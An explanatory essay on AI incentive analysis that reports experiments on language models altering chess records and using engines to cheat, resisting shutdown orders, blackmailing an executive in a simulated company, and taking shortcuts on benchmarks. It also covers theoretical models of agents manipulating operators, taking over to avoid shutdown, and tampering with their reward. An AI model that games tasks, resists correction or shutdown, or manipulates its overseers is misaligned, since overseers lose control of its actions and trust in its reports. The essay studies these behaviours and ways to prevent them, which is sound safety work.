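The first line is AlphaGo's diagram with the record of the game added. A legal move changes where the pieces stand, the computer records the new position, and the record determines who has won. A fault could also have corrupted the record of AlphaGo's games, but none of AlphaGo's moves could cause one. The language model has the same goal of winning, but the second branch of its diagram starts from its own command. A directed path therefore runs from the command through the edits to the result, so the diagram admits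 an unwanted control incentive on the edits as well as the wanted one on the pieces.

If the diagram had only one node for the stored game, the path test would give the same result for AlphaGo as for the language models, because legal moves also affect the outcome by changing the stored game. The analyst therefore has to use the rules of chess to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones before applying the test.

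Some models instead used a chess engine to choose their moves. They left the record intact and affected the game by moving the pieces, which the designers want the model to have an incentive to control. The diagram would need yet another node, for outside help, to show what is wrong with this.

Designers can also limit a model's actions so that it cannot edit the game. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark of more than 50 language models, lets a model only look at the board, ask for the legal moves or make a move, and a program checks each request before it reaches the game. Since a chess player needs no other actions, the restriction does not hinder honest play, unlike the general impact penalty that made the Go program abandon its stones. Limited to honest play, many of the models did poorly even against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. An agent that writes or repairs software could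 not do its job under such a restriction, because it needs the shell.

### When honest play is losing

Suppose an agent cares only about winning, and an attempt to alter the game works one time in six and otherwise forfeits the game. (This is roughly o1-preview's success rate per attempt, since it tried in 37% of runs and succeeded in 6%.) The agent does better by interfering whenever its chance of winning honestly is below one in six. It would play chess against a beginner whom it beats nine times in ten, but its chance of beating Stockfish honestly is close to zero, so even a small chance of altering the game is worth taking. According to Ward's quotation from the revised study, o3 had no normal wins.

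The agent has an incentive to make the edits against both opponents, but against the beginner the wanted incentive is stronger, just as the incentive to defend the stones was stronger than the one on the server. A developer who tested such an agent only in games it could win would see it make only legal moves.

By this reasoning, o1-preview should have interfered in every run, since it had almost nothing to lose, but it tried to in only slightly more than a third. It may not have noticed the opportunity in the other runs, or its choices may have depended on something besides winning.

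Gerson and Aditya tried to tell these explanations apart in a two-week project with o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using an adapted version of Palisade's chess game and a larger form of tic-tac-toe. In the tic-tac-toe game, a win added 10 points and a draw or loss subtracted 1. The model first read the program that ran the game, so that it would know about any weaknesses, and then played a practice game, which it lost. In the official game it could buy hints, which made it possible to win without cheating. The researchers varied the price of the hints and ran 20 games at each price.

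If one hint is enough to win and cheating always works, a model earns 10 − *k* points by taking a hint that deducts *k* points, and 10 points by cheating. An agent that aimed only to maximise points would always cheat. All three models took the hint in many games when *k* was small, and moved steadily towards cheating as *k* rose. This is what one would expect if a model treated cheating as a loss of *c* points, and so took the hint when *k* was less than *c*. A fixed *c* would make the switch sudden, so the gradual change suggests that *c*, or the model's estimate of its chances, varied from run to run. Gerson and Aditya leave open whether the models were weighing points against a bias against cheating.

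When a hint deducts 11 points, a win with a hint is worth no more than a loss, and the three models almost never took one. Three weaker models (o3-mini and two open-weight models from OpenAI) often still did. An analysis of their incentives would have predicted their behaviour badly, because their choices did not fit the scoring.

Both o3 and GPT-5 cheated more and bought more hints after losing the practice game than after winning it. So the models responded to how hard the game seemed, as the calculation above would suggest. Telling o3 that it had lost had little effect, and telling GPT-5 the same had a weaker effect than a real loss.

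### Objections to the study

The most common criticism is that Palisade's instruction was vague. Palisade asked the models to win, which is not quite the same as asking them to play, and gave them wide access to the computer. Editing a stored game is often innocent; a programmer might do it to check whether an engine resigns when it is far behind. Critics compare the model to someone locked in a room whose door opens only when a chess engine loses. Few people would call that person a cheat for changing the position. On this view, we can learn little about the models from the result.

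Defenders of the study reply that the models know the rules of chess, and that most of the original seven didn't tamper with the game under the same prompt. The critics answer that knowing the rules doesn't settle whether the task is a chess game or a puzzle that contains one. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the models behaved differently, unless some understood the situation better than others. People will also often give capable agents instructions with gaps, so it is useful to know how an agent fills them even when the instruction is at fault.

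Other benchmarks use prompts that leave less room for interpretation. *Game Arena* (2026) tells models to "play your strongest move", because a model might otherwise take the task to be a friendly or entertaining game. That prompt asks for strong moves, while Palisade's specified only the outcome.

López and Alfaro make a related complaint about the word "cheating" in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*. They object that the coverage implied a basic form of consciousness. Neither the finding nor the definition of a control incentive requires consciousness.

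The number of runs is a smaller problem. TIME reports hundreds of trials per model, while Ward gives 123 for o1-preview in the revision. If 36% of 123 runs were positive, the true rate probably lies between about 28% and 45%, which is precise enough to distinguish o1-preview from o3. The classification of runs adds more uncertainty, because the study's judges disagreed on up to a quarter of them.

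The chess experiments also used only one setting, and an artificial one. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner describe it as a toy in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). They built eight others, including customer service and data entry, in which a model could score well by doing something its users did not intend. Every model they tested did so in most of the settings. A low rate at chess would still be weak evidence that a model is safe elsewhere, because rates can differ widely between settings. In the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench test, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 took the improper shortcut in 5% of certain game tasks and in 100% of tasks such as writing reports, according to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026).

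### A test with a 2026 model

The small experiment in echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, which a consultant published in September 2026, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at chess. According to the prompt, the test measured the model's own chess ability and only a win would score. A service on the machine could analyse positions with the opponent's engine, and the task did not forbid using this service. Astra used it in three of ten games. In one of them it announced that it would do so, ran 63 searches and won.

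In ten further games, the task came after a 95-word request for honesty and integrity that did not mention chess engines. Astra played all ten games to the end without using the service, and lost them all. The difference could be due to chance. If the request had no effect and Astra was going to use the service in three of the twenty games anyway, there was about a one in ten chance that all three would be among the games without the request.

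According to echohive, the test came from another group, Goodhart Labs, which had found engine use in 18 of 20 games with Astra. The two experiments used different software to run the model and different reasoning settings, so the drop from 90% to 30% also shows how much such details matter. Both experiments concern outside help rather than edits to the record, so they address Palisade's question but do not replicate its main finding.

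### Training or a reading of the request

Someone who drew the diagram before Palisade's experiment could have found the unwanted path. The models needed the shell to enter their moves, so the arrow from command to edits followed from the design, unlike the hidden route through the player's buttons in Super Mario. The diagram would have been a good reason to guard the record. But nobody could have used it to predict the models' rates, which ran from zero to 88% even though all the models shared the same diagram.

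The contents of the utility node are also less clear than with AlphaGo. AlphaGo's training rewarded it for winning at Go, whereas the language models' developers had not trained them for this task, and the word "win" came from the prompt. A model might pursue a win because training had rewarded it for completing tasks by whatever means worked. Or it might be trying to do what the user wanted, and have concluded that this was to win by any means.

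Suppose instead that the model understood the user to want a fair win, and so valued a win with an edited record at zero. The path from command through edits to utility would still exist, so the path test would give the same result as for a model willing to cheat. If the model had any chance of winning honestly, it would even have a control incentive on the edits, because an edit would make the win worthless. But it would use its influence to keep the record unedited.

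There is evidence that training contributes to this behavior. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that rewarding models for solving hard problems trains them "to be relentless". Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the model exploited its instructions more often after training, by 32% to 170%. The increase was 56% for the pair ending in DeepSeek R1, one of the two models that interfered unprompted in Palisade's first study. The increase was much larger on coding tasks than on others, which fits the idea that models carry over habits from the tasks they trained on. However, training may also make a model better at spotting an opportunity, and the comparison cannot fully separate that from a greater willingness to take it.

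The models' written reasoning supports more than one explanation of why they cheated. In its remark about winning fairly, o1-preview was interpreting the request, but the remark may also be an excuse. Gerson and Aditya restarted GPT-5 from the point just after it had lost the practice game. They did this 200 times, and it cheated in 43 of the runs. They reproduce ten summaries of its reasoning in which it voiced ethical doubts before cheating. In several of these, it also noted that the instructions did not forbid what it was considering. The summaries leave out much of the original reasoning, and Gerson and Aditya do not claim to have established why it cheated.

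A clear prohibition should separate the two explanations better, since a model that had only misread the request would then stop. In the experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, telling models not to exploit a particular feature of the task reduced the behaviour substantially but did not end it. Britain's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests with clear rules, and five recent models still broke them in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, as reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Misreading may explain much of the behaviour in the chess experiments, but it can't explain those violations. The institute found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and attributed much of the difference between models to how developers had trained them.

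## Agents that can be switched off

A language model with shell access may be able to affect the server it runs on, which a Go program cannot do through its moves. The model might therefore be able to keep itself switched on. It has a control incentive to do so only if staying on also raises its utility, and that depends on how its designers score it.

### How staying on becomes a means

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, take the example of a future chatbot whose developers train it to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The bot could steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop. It could also ignore the request and open a new chat window. To cover both, their diagram has separate nodes for the agent's early actions, the person's instruction, the agent's response and whether the agent is still running afterwards. With the task added, it looks like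 this:

$$\text{early actions} \longrightarrow \text{instruction} \longrightarrow \text{response} \longrightarrow \text{still running} \longrightarrow \text{utility}$$

$$\text{early actions} \longrightarrow \text{task} \longrightarrow \text{utility}$$

The response and the shutdown need separate nodes because an agent may try to stop and fail, for instance if it has started other programs that keep running without it. A person may also cut the power, which stops the agent however it responds.

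An agent that earns reward for as long as it operates has the whole upper path in its diagram, because it earns nothing after it stops. A program that learns from simulated games, as AlphaGo did, has no such path, because a game gets no score, rather than a low one, if an engineer stops the computer halfway through. Many agents lie between these cases. A coding agent rewarded for finishing a repair has a reason to keep running until the repair is done, but not afterwards.

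Suppose an agent processes invoices for a day, and there is a 0.2 probability that an operator will tell it to stop at noon. (The numbers are again invented.) A full day's work is worth 10 and half a day's work is worth 4. In the morning, the agent can block the channel that carries the instruction, which subtracts 1 from the day's value. Leaving the channel open has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. Blocking it guarantees 10 − 1 = 9, so blocking is the optimal policy. If the probability of an instruction were below one in six, leaving the channel open would be optimal, though the agent would still have the control incentive.

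Now suppose the agent can also check its work twice, which lowers its payoff by 0.3 and halves the chance that the operator steps in. Its expected payoff is then 10 − 0.3 − 0.1 × 6 = 9.1, which is higher than if it blocks the channel. The operator would welcome an agent that stayed on this way. An incentive to keep running can therefore lead an agent to work carefully. Designers fear an agent that gains more by interfering with the operator than by fixing what the operator objects to.

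### Compensating the agent for being stopped

Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy in 2010 called utility indifference, which pays the agent for what it loses when someone stops it. The agent has a normal utility for its task and a separate shutdown utility that applies once the instruction arrives. The designers then add a compensating reward in the second case:

$$\text{compensation} = \mathbb{E}[\text{normal utility} \mid \text{no instruction}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{shutdown utility} \mid \text{instruction}]$$

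Suppose the invoice agent's shutdown utility is 0 if everything stops and −20 if anything carries on. If the agent leaves the channel open, the compensation is 10 − 0 = 10, so it gets 10 whether nobody stops it or somebody does and it obeys. If it blocks the channel, it gets 9. It therefore leaves the channel open, and it obeys an instruction to stop because carrying on would give it 20 less.

After this change, the agent keeps the wanted incentives on the task. Until it is told to shut down, it works as though it never will be, so it has the same reason to process invoices well. But it no longer has a reason to double-check its work just to keep the operator content. This is a loss if the operator was complaining about faults that the agent's utility function didn't account for.

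A worse problem appears when the agent can hand part of its work to a second program that nobody can stop. Suppose this raises the value of a full day's work to 10.5. If the shutdown instruction comes, the second program carries on and the shutdown utility is −20. But the compensation rises to 10.5 + 20 = 30.5, so the agent still ends up with 10.5. The compensation cancels the penalty meant to make the agent stop properly, so the agent delegates. For the same reason, it has no incentive to maintain a stop button that matters only during a shutdown, or to keep notes for whoever takes over.

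Jessica Taylor's causal indifference (2016) fixes this. It adds the agent's scores in two imagined cases, one in which the instruction arrives and one in which it does not, and ignores the agent's influence on which case occurs. Delegating now scores 10.5 − 20 = −9.5, while working alone scores 10 + 0 = 10, so the agent works alone.

Both methods remove the control incentive on the instruction, but the agent may still change the instruction as a side effect. For example, the invoice agent might be able to send cheerful progress reports that make customers pay sooner but also mislead the operator. It would send them to get the payments sooner. Carey and Everitt construct a similar case, in which manipulating the operator earns the agent a little extra reward. Under either method, the agent manipulates the operator, who sometimes fails to stop it when stopping would be best. The operator's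 expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had been off.

People would also want the agent to have an incentive to influence the instruction by informing the operator. The operator needs the right information to give the right instruction, and often the agent has that information. An indifferent agent has no reason to share it, because the agent gains nothing if the operator decides well.

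Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is meant to keep that incentive. The agent's goal is to maximize the human's utility, but it isn't told what the human values, so it learns from what the human does and treats an instruction to stop as evidence. This keeps all the wanted incentives on the task. But the agent obeys only as far as its beliefs about the human favor obeying. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, an agent manipulates an operator because it believes it knows how the manipulation distorts the operator's requests and plans to correct for the distortion. If it is wrong about the distortion, the operator's expected utility is −2/3. Leaving the operator alone and doing as asked would have given +2/3, whichever belief about the distortion was right.

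### Obedience, caution and a vigilant overseer

Since each of these methods fails somewhere, Carey and Everitt also ask what behaviour would be enough to keep the human safe. They set the human's utility at 0 for a neutral outcome and state three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the human gives the instruction to shut down, the agent and everything it has started shut down with certainty.
- **Vigilance:** the human gives the instruction whenever, on the information available, carrying on would be worse than stopping. The agent has to make sure this is so.
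- **Caution:** if the agent were shut down, the human's expected utility would be at least 0.

Together these guarantee that the human's expected utility is not negative. When carrying on would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human gives the instruction to stop and an obedient agent follows it, so the outcome is the same as under shutdown. In every other situation, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, which by caution gives an expected utility of at least 0.

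Without caution, an agent could satisfy the other two conditions, obedience and vigilance, by making itself indispensable. If it had taken over a power grid that would fail without it, a vigilant human might never ask it to shut down. Obedience and vigilance alone still give the human a form of control. If the human's values changed and they kept asking for shutdown when it was needed, the agent would never leave them worse off than shutdown would. An agent that ignores instructions and relies on its own accurate reading of the human's wishes can't provide this control, because it fails anyone who simply wants to be obeyed.

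A harmless agent that shuts down the moment it starts can meet all three conditions, so the guarantee does little to ensure good performance. Carey and Everitt therefore suggest maximising the task reward subject to the conditions, which keeps as much of the wanted incentive as safety allows. But vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility, and designers who could specify that utility would hardly need a stop instruction, since they could make it the agent's goal. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and hope that rough substitutes will be enough, such as tools for detecting lies or penalties for actions that are hard to reverse.

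The conditions also permit some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer and also talk its overseer into giving it more computing power, as long as the overseer was better off on balance.

### Training an agent not to care how long it runs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes aiming instead for an agent that cares how well it does in a run of any given length but has no preference between lengths. Such an agent would pick a length at random and then do as well as it could within it. Thornley, Roman and colleagues first trained simple agents to do this on a small grid of squares (*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, 2024). Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended the method to more capable learners (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026).

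In one of their grids, the agent has two moves before it shuts down. It can reach a coin worth 2 in that time, or it can step on a button that delays the shutdown by one move and reach a coin worth 4. An ordinary reward would teach it to press the button every time. Cullen and colleagues instead let the agent play the same grid many times and pay it

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}} \times \frac{c}{m}$$

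for a coin of value *c*. The fraction divides the coin by *m*, the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose, so the coin worth 2 in a short run and the coin worth 4 in a long one both count as 1. The other factor discourages repetition. In it, *i* is the number of the current run, *k* is the number of lengths available, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and λ is 0.9. On the second run, the agent's reward is multiplied by about 0.95 if it repeats its first choice and by about 1.05 if it switches. But the agent can't remember what it chose before, so the only way it can vary its choice is to randomise. Thornley and his co-authors proved that the best policy for this reward picks each length equally often and collects as much as possible within each.

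Cullen and colleagues score the two achievements separately. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available at the length it chose. Neutrality is how evenly the agent spreads its choices among lengths. With two lengths, neutrality runs from 0, for an agent that always picks the same one, to 1, for an even split. On 200 grids not used in training, agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.74 and 0.75 on usefulness and 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality. A language model that answered written versions of the problem scored 1.0 and 0.96. If an agent behaved the same way in every two-length grid, a neutrality of 0.75 would mean a split of about 79 to 21, and 0.96 would mean about 62 to 38.

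The grid agents were also 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained on the ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely. However, the usefulness measure doesn't count what an agent gives up by choosing a short run. In the grid with two coins, an agent that always presses the button collects 4, while a perfectly neutral and useful one averages 3.

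Thorstad (2026) presses this objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A neutral agent forgoes more coins as the longer run offers more, and the number it can forgo has no limit. In a grid with two run lengths, the proportion lost can approach but never reach one half. Cullen and colleagues accept that total coins would be closer to what people mean by useful. But an agent would have to prefer longer runs to score well on that measure, and that is the preference they want to remove.

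How much an agent's performance suffers from being neutral about when it is shut down depends on how often it can do better work only by postponing shutdown. If this is rare, performance suffers little, because the agent still has its full incentive to do well in whatever time it has. According to the theory, a neutral agent that is uncertain when it will stop acts as though it could not affect the chance of shutdown, so it would not give up anything to change that chance.

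Training has made language models only partly neutral about when they are shut down. A later post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents*, gives results for models in a situation unlike their training, where they could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. A fully neutral agent would never do this. The training cut the average probability of doing it from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model.

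### Language models told that they will be shut down

Nobody designed the language models now in use to be neutral about shutdown. In 2025, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which also ran the chess study, and two colleagues tested how thirteen of these models respond to it. According to Thorstad, each model had to solve a list of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it was told that its next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still went on to answer later problems.

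OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when nobody had asked them to allow it. They had the incentive that the diagram admits, because the shutdown would have kept them from finishing their task. When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the message explained that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and 2% when the message gave the shutdown priority over every other instruction.

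The placement of the instruction also mattered. *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes the researchers as finding that most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing directions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. It reports resistance rates as high as 97% among models explicitly told to allow shutdown. This is higher than Thorstad's figures, possibly because the instruction was placed differently.

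Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the models had conflicting instructions to complete the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from doing so. When the researchers told three leading models exactly how to comply, by continuing to the next task and letting the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they gave the models a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

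An agent that valued its own survival should have resisted most in that last test. The result fits models that were trying to follow their instructions but misjudged which took priority. That would also explain why o3 and GPT-5 almost never resisted when given a plain instruction. Grok 4 is harder to explain this way, because it was told clearly that the shutdown should override its task and usually ignored this.

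Thorstad adds that the study covers a single harmless task and that most of the trouble comes from one model. The second point holds for instructions in the user's message but is hard to reconcile with the finding about the system prompt. As with the chess study, an ambiguous instruction may excuse a model's behavior, but operators will not always give clear instructions.

Threats can provoke worse behaviour. *The Law of Stop* describes an Anthropic study in which, after learning that they would be decommissioned, leading models in a simulated company blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. The scenario was built to tempt them, so the figures are better evidence of what the models can do than of how often they would do it.

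### Orders to stop in the middle of ordinary work

The newest test avoids both the special scenario and some of the ambiguity. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted an order to stop into recordings of agents at work. The recordings came from two collections of software tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real developers' sessions with a coding assistant. Seven models each read the recordings up to and including the order, then responded. They could check a digital signature to see whether the order came from their trusted operator. Each model was tested on six wordings of the order at ten positions in each of 150 recordings, for 63,000 trials in all.

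The models failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. These rates are far below those of 2025, but they don't show that models have improved, because both the models and the test are different. In the maths test, the model learned that a shutdown was coming, while in most wordings of this one, someone told it to stop.

In an earlier version of the test, the models had no way to check the order. Biyani and colleagues also hid false orders in files that the models read while working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

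| Model | Did not stop, could check the order | Did not stop, could not check | Stopped for a false order, could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

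An agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage, so its operators want it to keep running when a stranger tells it to stop. The same control incentive is unwanted when the order is genuine. Without a signature to check, a model can only reduce one error, obeying strangers or ignoring genuine orders, by making more of the other. Gemini and Qwen err in opposite directions. With a signature to check, Fable 5 went from ignoring almost a quarter of the genuine orders to ignoring none. This remedy requires little change, because it gives the agent information it lacked and leaves its incentives on the task alone.

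In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the shutdown order's signature and found it genuine. In 18.5% of all the failures, the model agreed to stop but chose the reply that postpones a shutdown, which seems to have been a clerical error. In about a quarter, it gave the task as its reason for continuing. Kimi, for example, verified one order and then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its finished repair. When told to stop because its budget was nearly spent, it took the warning as a reason to hurry.

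If agents act on the value of finishing a task, they should be hardest to stop near the end, when little work remains. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3% early in the recordings to 1.2% late, and DeepSeek's rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. But on Terminal-Bench the overall rate peaked in the middle, and Qwen's fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because Qwen dismissed the order as suspicious less often. Suspicion was the most common stated reason on Terminal-Bench, at 39% of failures. A stated reason may not be the actual cause, though, and half of the failures on SWE-bench had no stated reason.

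In most failures on the two task collections, the model simply kept working on its task. The researchers did not execute the commands the models issued, so the test measures whether a model stops when told to, not what it would do to avoid being stopped.

### Do almost all goals favour avoiding shutdown?

Saklakov (2026) claims in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* that for almost all reward functions, an agent whose goals give no weight to human control does best by preventing its own shutdown. This claim is much stronger than the experiments above could support.

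The model behind the claim is simple. An agent earns a reward of 1 at every step while it runs and nothing after shutdown. Humans shut it down with probability *p* at each step. It multiplies rewards by a factor γ for every step it has to wait for them. At any time it can take over, which costs *C*, uses up one step and makes it safe for ever. Taking over is worth it when

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - C \;>\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

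With γ = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01, the left side is 99 − *C* and the right side is 50.25, so the agent takes over if *C* is below 48.75. With γ = 0.5, it never takes over, even if *C* is zero and the chance of shutdown is 50% at every step. Saklakov notes that such an agent might also be poor at long tasks. Making an agent short-sighted therefore weakens the incentives it needs to perform well, along with the incentive to take over.

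These results cover one reward function, and the claim about "almost all" reward functions rests on other work. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in many decision problems, most reward functions favour keeping options open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that their result depends on modelling shutdown as a state that leads only to itself. If a patient agent can settle in any of ten states, one of which is being off, and the rewards are assigned at random, being off has the highest reward one time in ten. Most reward functions therefore favour staying on, but almost all would do so only if there were a very large number of alternatives to being off.

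The claim also depends on whether the agent's rewards while running are above or below zero, the reward for being off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) cites a 2016 result that an agent with negative rewards while it runs and zero once it is off seeks shutdown at once. Similarly, changing the reward per step from 1 to −1 in Saklakov's model makes the agent prefer shutdown to a takeover. With the numbers above, waiting for shutdown is worth −50.25 and a takeover at most −99. Saklakov sets such rewards aside as unnatural, but a designer who penalizes an agent for every step to make it hurry can produce them by accident.

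Designers also don't pick rewards at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to allow for training. They consider the reward functions that would explain an agent's behaviour in training, and a new situation in which it could shut down. From any of these functions that favours shutdown, they make others that don't by swapping the reward of the off state with that of a state the agent could keep returning to. If all the functions are equally likely, the agent will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects to treating them as equally likely, because this implies that training teaches an agent nothing about situations it has not met. A model that has learned to follow orders to stop in many settings will probably follow them in a slightly different one. The low failure rates that Biyani and colleagues found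 support his objection for ordinary work, but they aren't evidence about situations far from any training.

Saklakov's other assumptions fit today's deployed systems poorly. In the model, a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, the agent with γ = 0.99 would need a better than 51% chance of success, even with no other penalty for trying. The model also fixes the probability of shutdown, so the agent cannot lower it by behaving well. If good conduct halved *p* to 0.005, cooperating would be worth about 67 instead of 50, and the agent would gain less from a takeover.

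The endless horizon matters most, because a coding agent works on a task that ends. If the agent has 50 steps left, weighs them all equally and faces a 1% chance of shutdown at each, a takeover would gain it at most 9.5 steps of reward. With 500 steps left, it would gain about 400. The incentive that Saklakov describes may therefore be weak in agents now used for short jobs, but it will grow as people give agents longer jobs, unless training or reward design removes it.

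## Agents that can reach their own reward or score

An agent that stays switched on can keep earning reward, but normally it still has to do its task. Some agents can get reward without doing the task, because they can influence the program or person that calculates it. Reward tampering means raising one's reward by changing how it is computed or recorded. The language models that edited a stored chess game did something similar, because the record they changed determined who had won.

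### Diamonds, rocks and a reward function within reach

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study the problem on a small grid of squares. An agent walks around the grid and pushes diamonds and rocks. Its designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. At each step the agent receives the reward

$$R = \theta_{d} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{r} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

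The reward function consists of the two values θ, one for diamonds and one for rocks. The designers want +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but they started the agent with the signs reversed. A user stands on one square and corrects both values if the agent passes. Each value also has its own square, and the agent flips that value between +1 and −1 by stepping there.

For simplicity, suppose the grid holds one diamond and one rock. The reward at each step depends on what is in the goal area and which reward function is in use.

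| In the goal area | Original function | After the user's correction | Both values set to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the total reward it receives. If the run is long enough, its best plan is to set both values to +1 and push in both objects. It then receives 2 per step for a result that its designers value at 0. The diagram has two paths:

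$$\text{action} \longrightarrow \text{objects} \longrightarrow \text{reward}$$

$$\text{action} \longrightarrow \text{reward function} \longrightarrow \text{reward}$$

The agent has a wanted incentive to influence its reward along the path through the objects, and an unwanted one to influence it along the path through the reward function. We can check for the unwanted incentive by keeping the agent's plan but setting only the reward function to what it would have been if the agent had walked past the user and touched nothing. The agent would then earn 0 per step from the two objects instead of 2.

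The designers want the agent to have some effect on its reward function, because they want it to walk past the user and be corrected. Avoiding the user is as bad as visiting the value squares. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering by the conditions that people assumed when they set up the reward, such as that the agent would not avoid the user. To tell whether an agent is tampering, someone has to specify which squares count as the reward function and how it ought to change, because a list of squares, moves and rewards doesn't include that information.

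### Judging plans by the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, when he was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. In this approach, called current-reward-function optimisation, the agent scores the imagined future under each plan with the reward function it has now, even if the plan would change that function. This removes the path from a later reward function to the reward the agent plans for. On the grid, an agent with the original function expects a reward of 1 per step from bringing in the rock whether or not it flips any values, so it gains nothing directly by flipping them.

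The reward function can still affect the outcome by a longer path, because tomorrow's function will determine what the agent does tomorrow, and so which objects end up in the goal area. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to keep its current function. On the grid, it walks around the user, who would correct that function, and collects the rock, which its designers value at −1 per step. An agent that plans as though its reward function will never change lacks this reason. It heads for the rock, crosses the user's square on the way, and fetches the diamond once its function has been corrected.

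A designer may not notice which of these agents they are building, because that can depend on the learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning tends to ignore future changes to its aims, while some variants of SARSA, a similar method, take them into account. They also think which kind is better depends on the use, since an agent that protects its reward function will also guard it against accidents, while one that ignores changes will let people correct it.

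The case for this design rests on diagrams and worked examples. These don't measure how much performance the design loses, but the examples show where it would lose some. An agent that ignores future changes may haul rocks into the goal area and later have to haul them out again. It also has no reason to seek a correction, so if the user's square had been off its route, it would have gone on collecting rocks. Similarly, the invoice agent lost its reason to keep its operator informed when its designers made it indifferent to being stopped.

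Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the method meant to keep the shutdown agent interested in its operator's wishes, closes this gap. Everitt and colleagues report that an agent using this method visits the user on the grid as soon as it can. The drawback is that the agent has an incentive to get information, which could lead it to interrogate the user by force.

Even the agent that lets itself be corrected lacks an incentive to change its reward function only if two assumptions hold. The function must score the state of the world rather than itself, and it must not affect the world directly. The second assumption fails if other people or programs can read the function, since the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The design also doesn't prevent the agent from feeding the function false information, for instance by covering a camera.

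### Scoring an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) considers a harder case, in which the agent can reach every channel that carries feedback to it. An overseer gives approval, a score for how good an action is, counting all its later consequences, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step. If the agent gets a score for the action it has just taken, and that action interfered with the channel, the inflated score reinforces the interference. Decoupled approval therefore separates the action taken from the action scored. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks the overseer to score the other.

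As an invented example, suppose that working deserves an approval of 1 and tampering 0, but that tampering adds 10 to any score the channel carries at that step. An agent scored on what it does gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering. Suppose instead that a decoupled agent carries out each action half the time, whichever action it asks about. Asking about working then returns an average score of 1 + 5 = 6, and asking about tampering returns 0 + 5 = 5. Working scores 1 higher, and still would if tampering added 1,000. The agent's actions still affect the channel, but they no longer favour the action being evaluated. Uesato and colleagues prove that, in expectation, learning then proceeds as if the channel had not been tampered with, provided that tampering shifts the score by the same amount whatever the question.

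The method was tested in a simulated three-dimensional world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor recorded the feedback, so an agent could change its score by pushing a block. Small apples were worth 1, and a large apple behind a door that the agent could unlock was worth 10. Taking the large apple ended the episode. The table shows how often the agents tampered and the value of the apples they collected.

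| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Value of apples collected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
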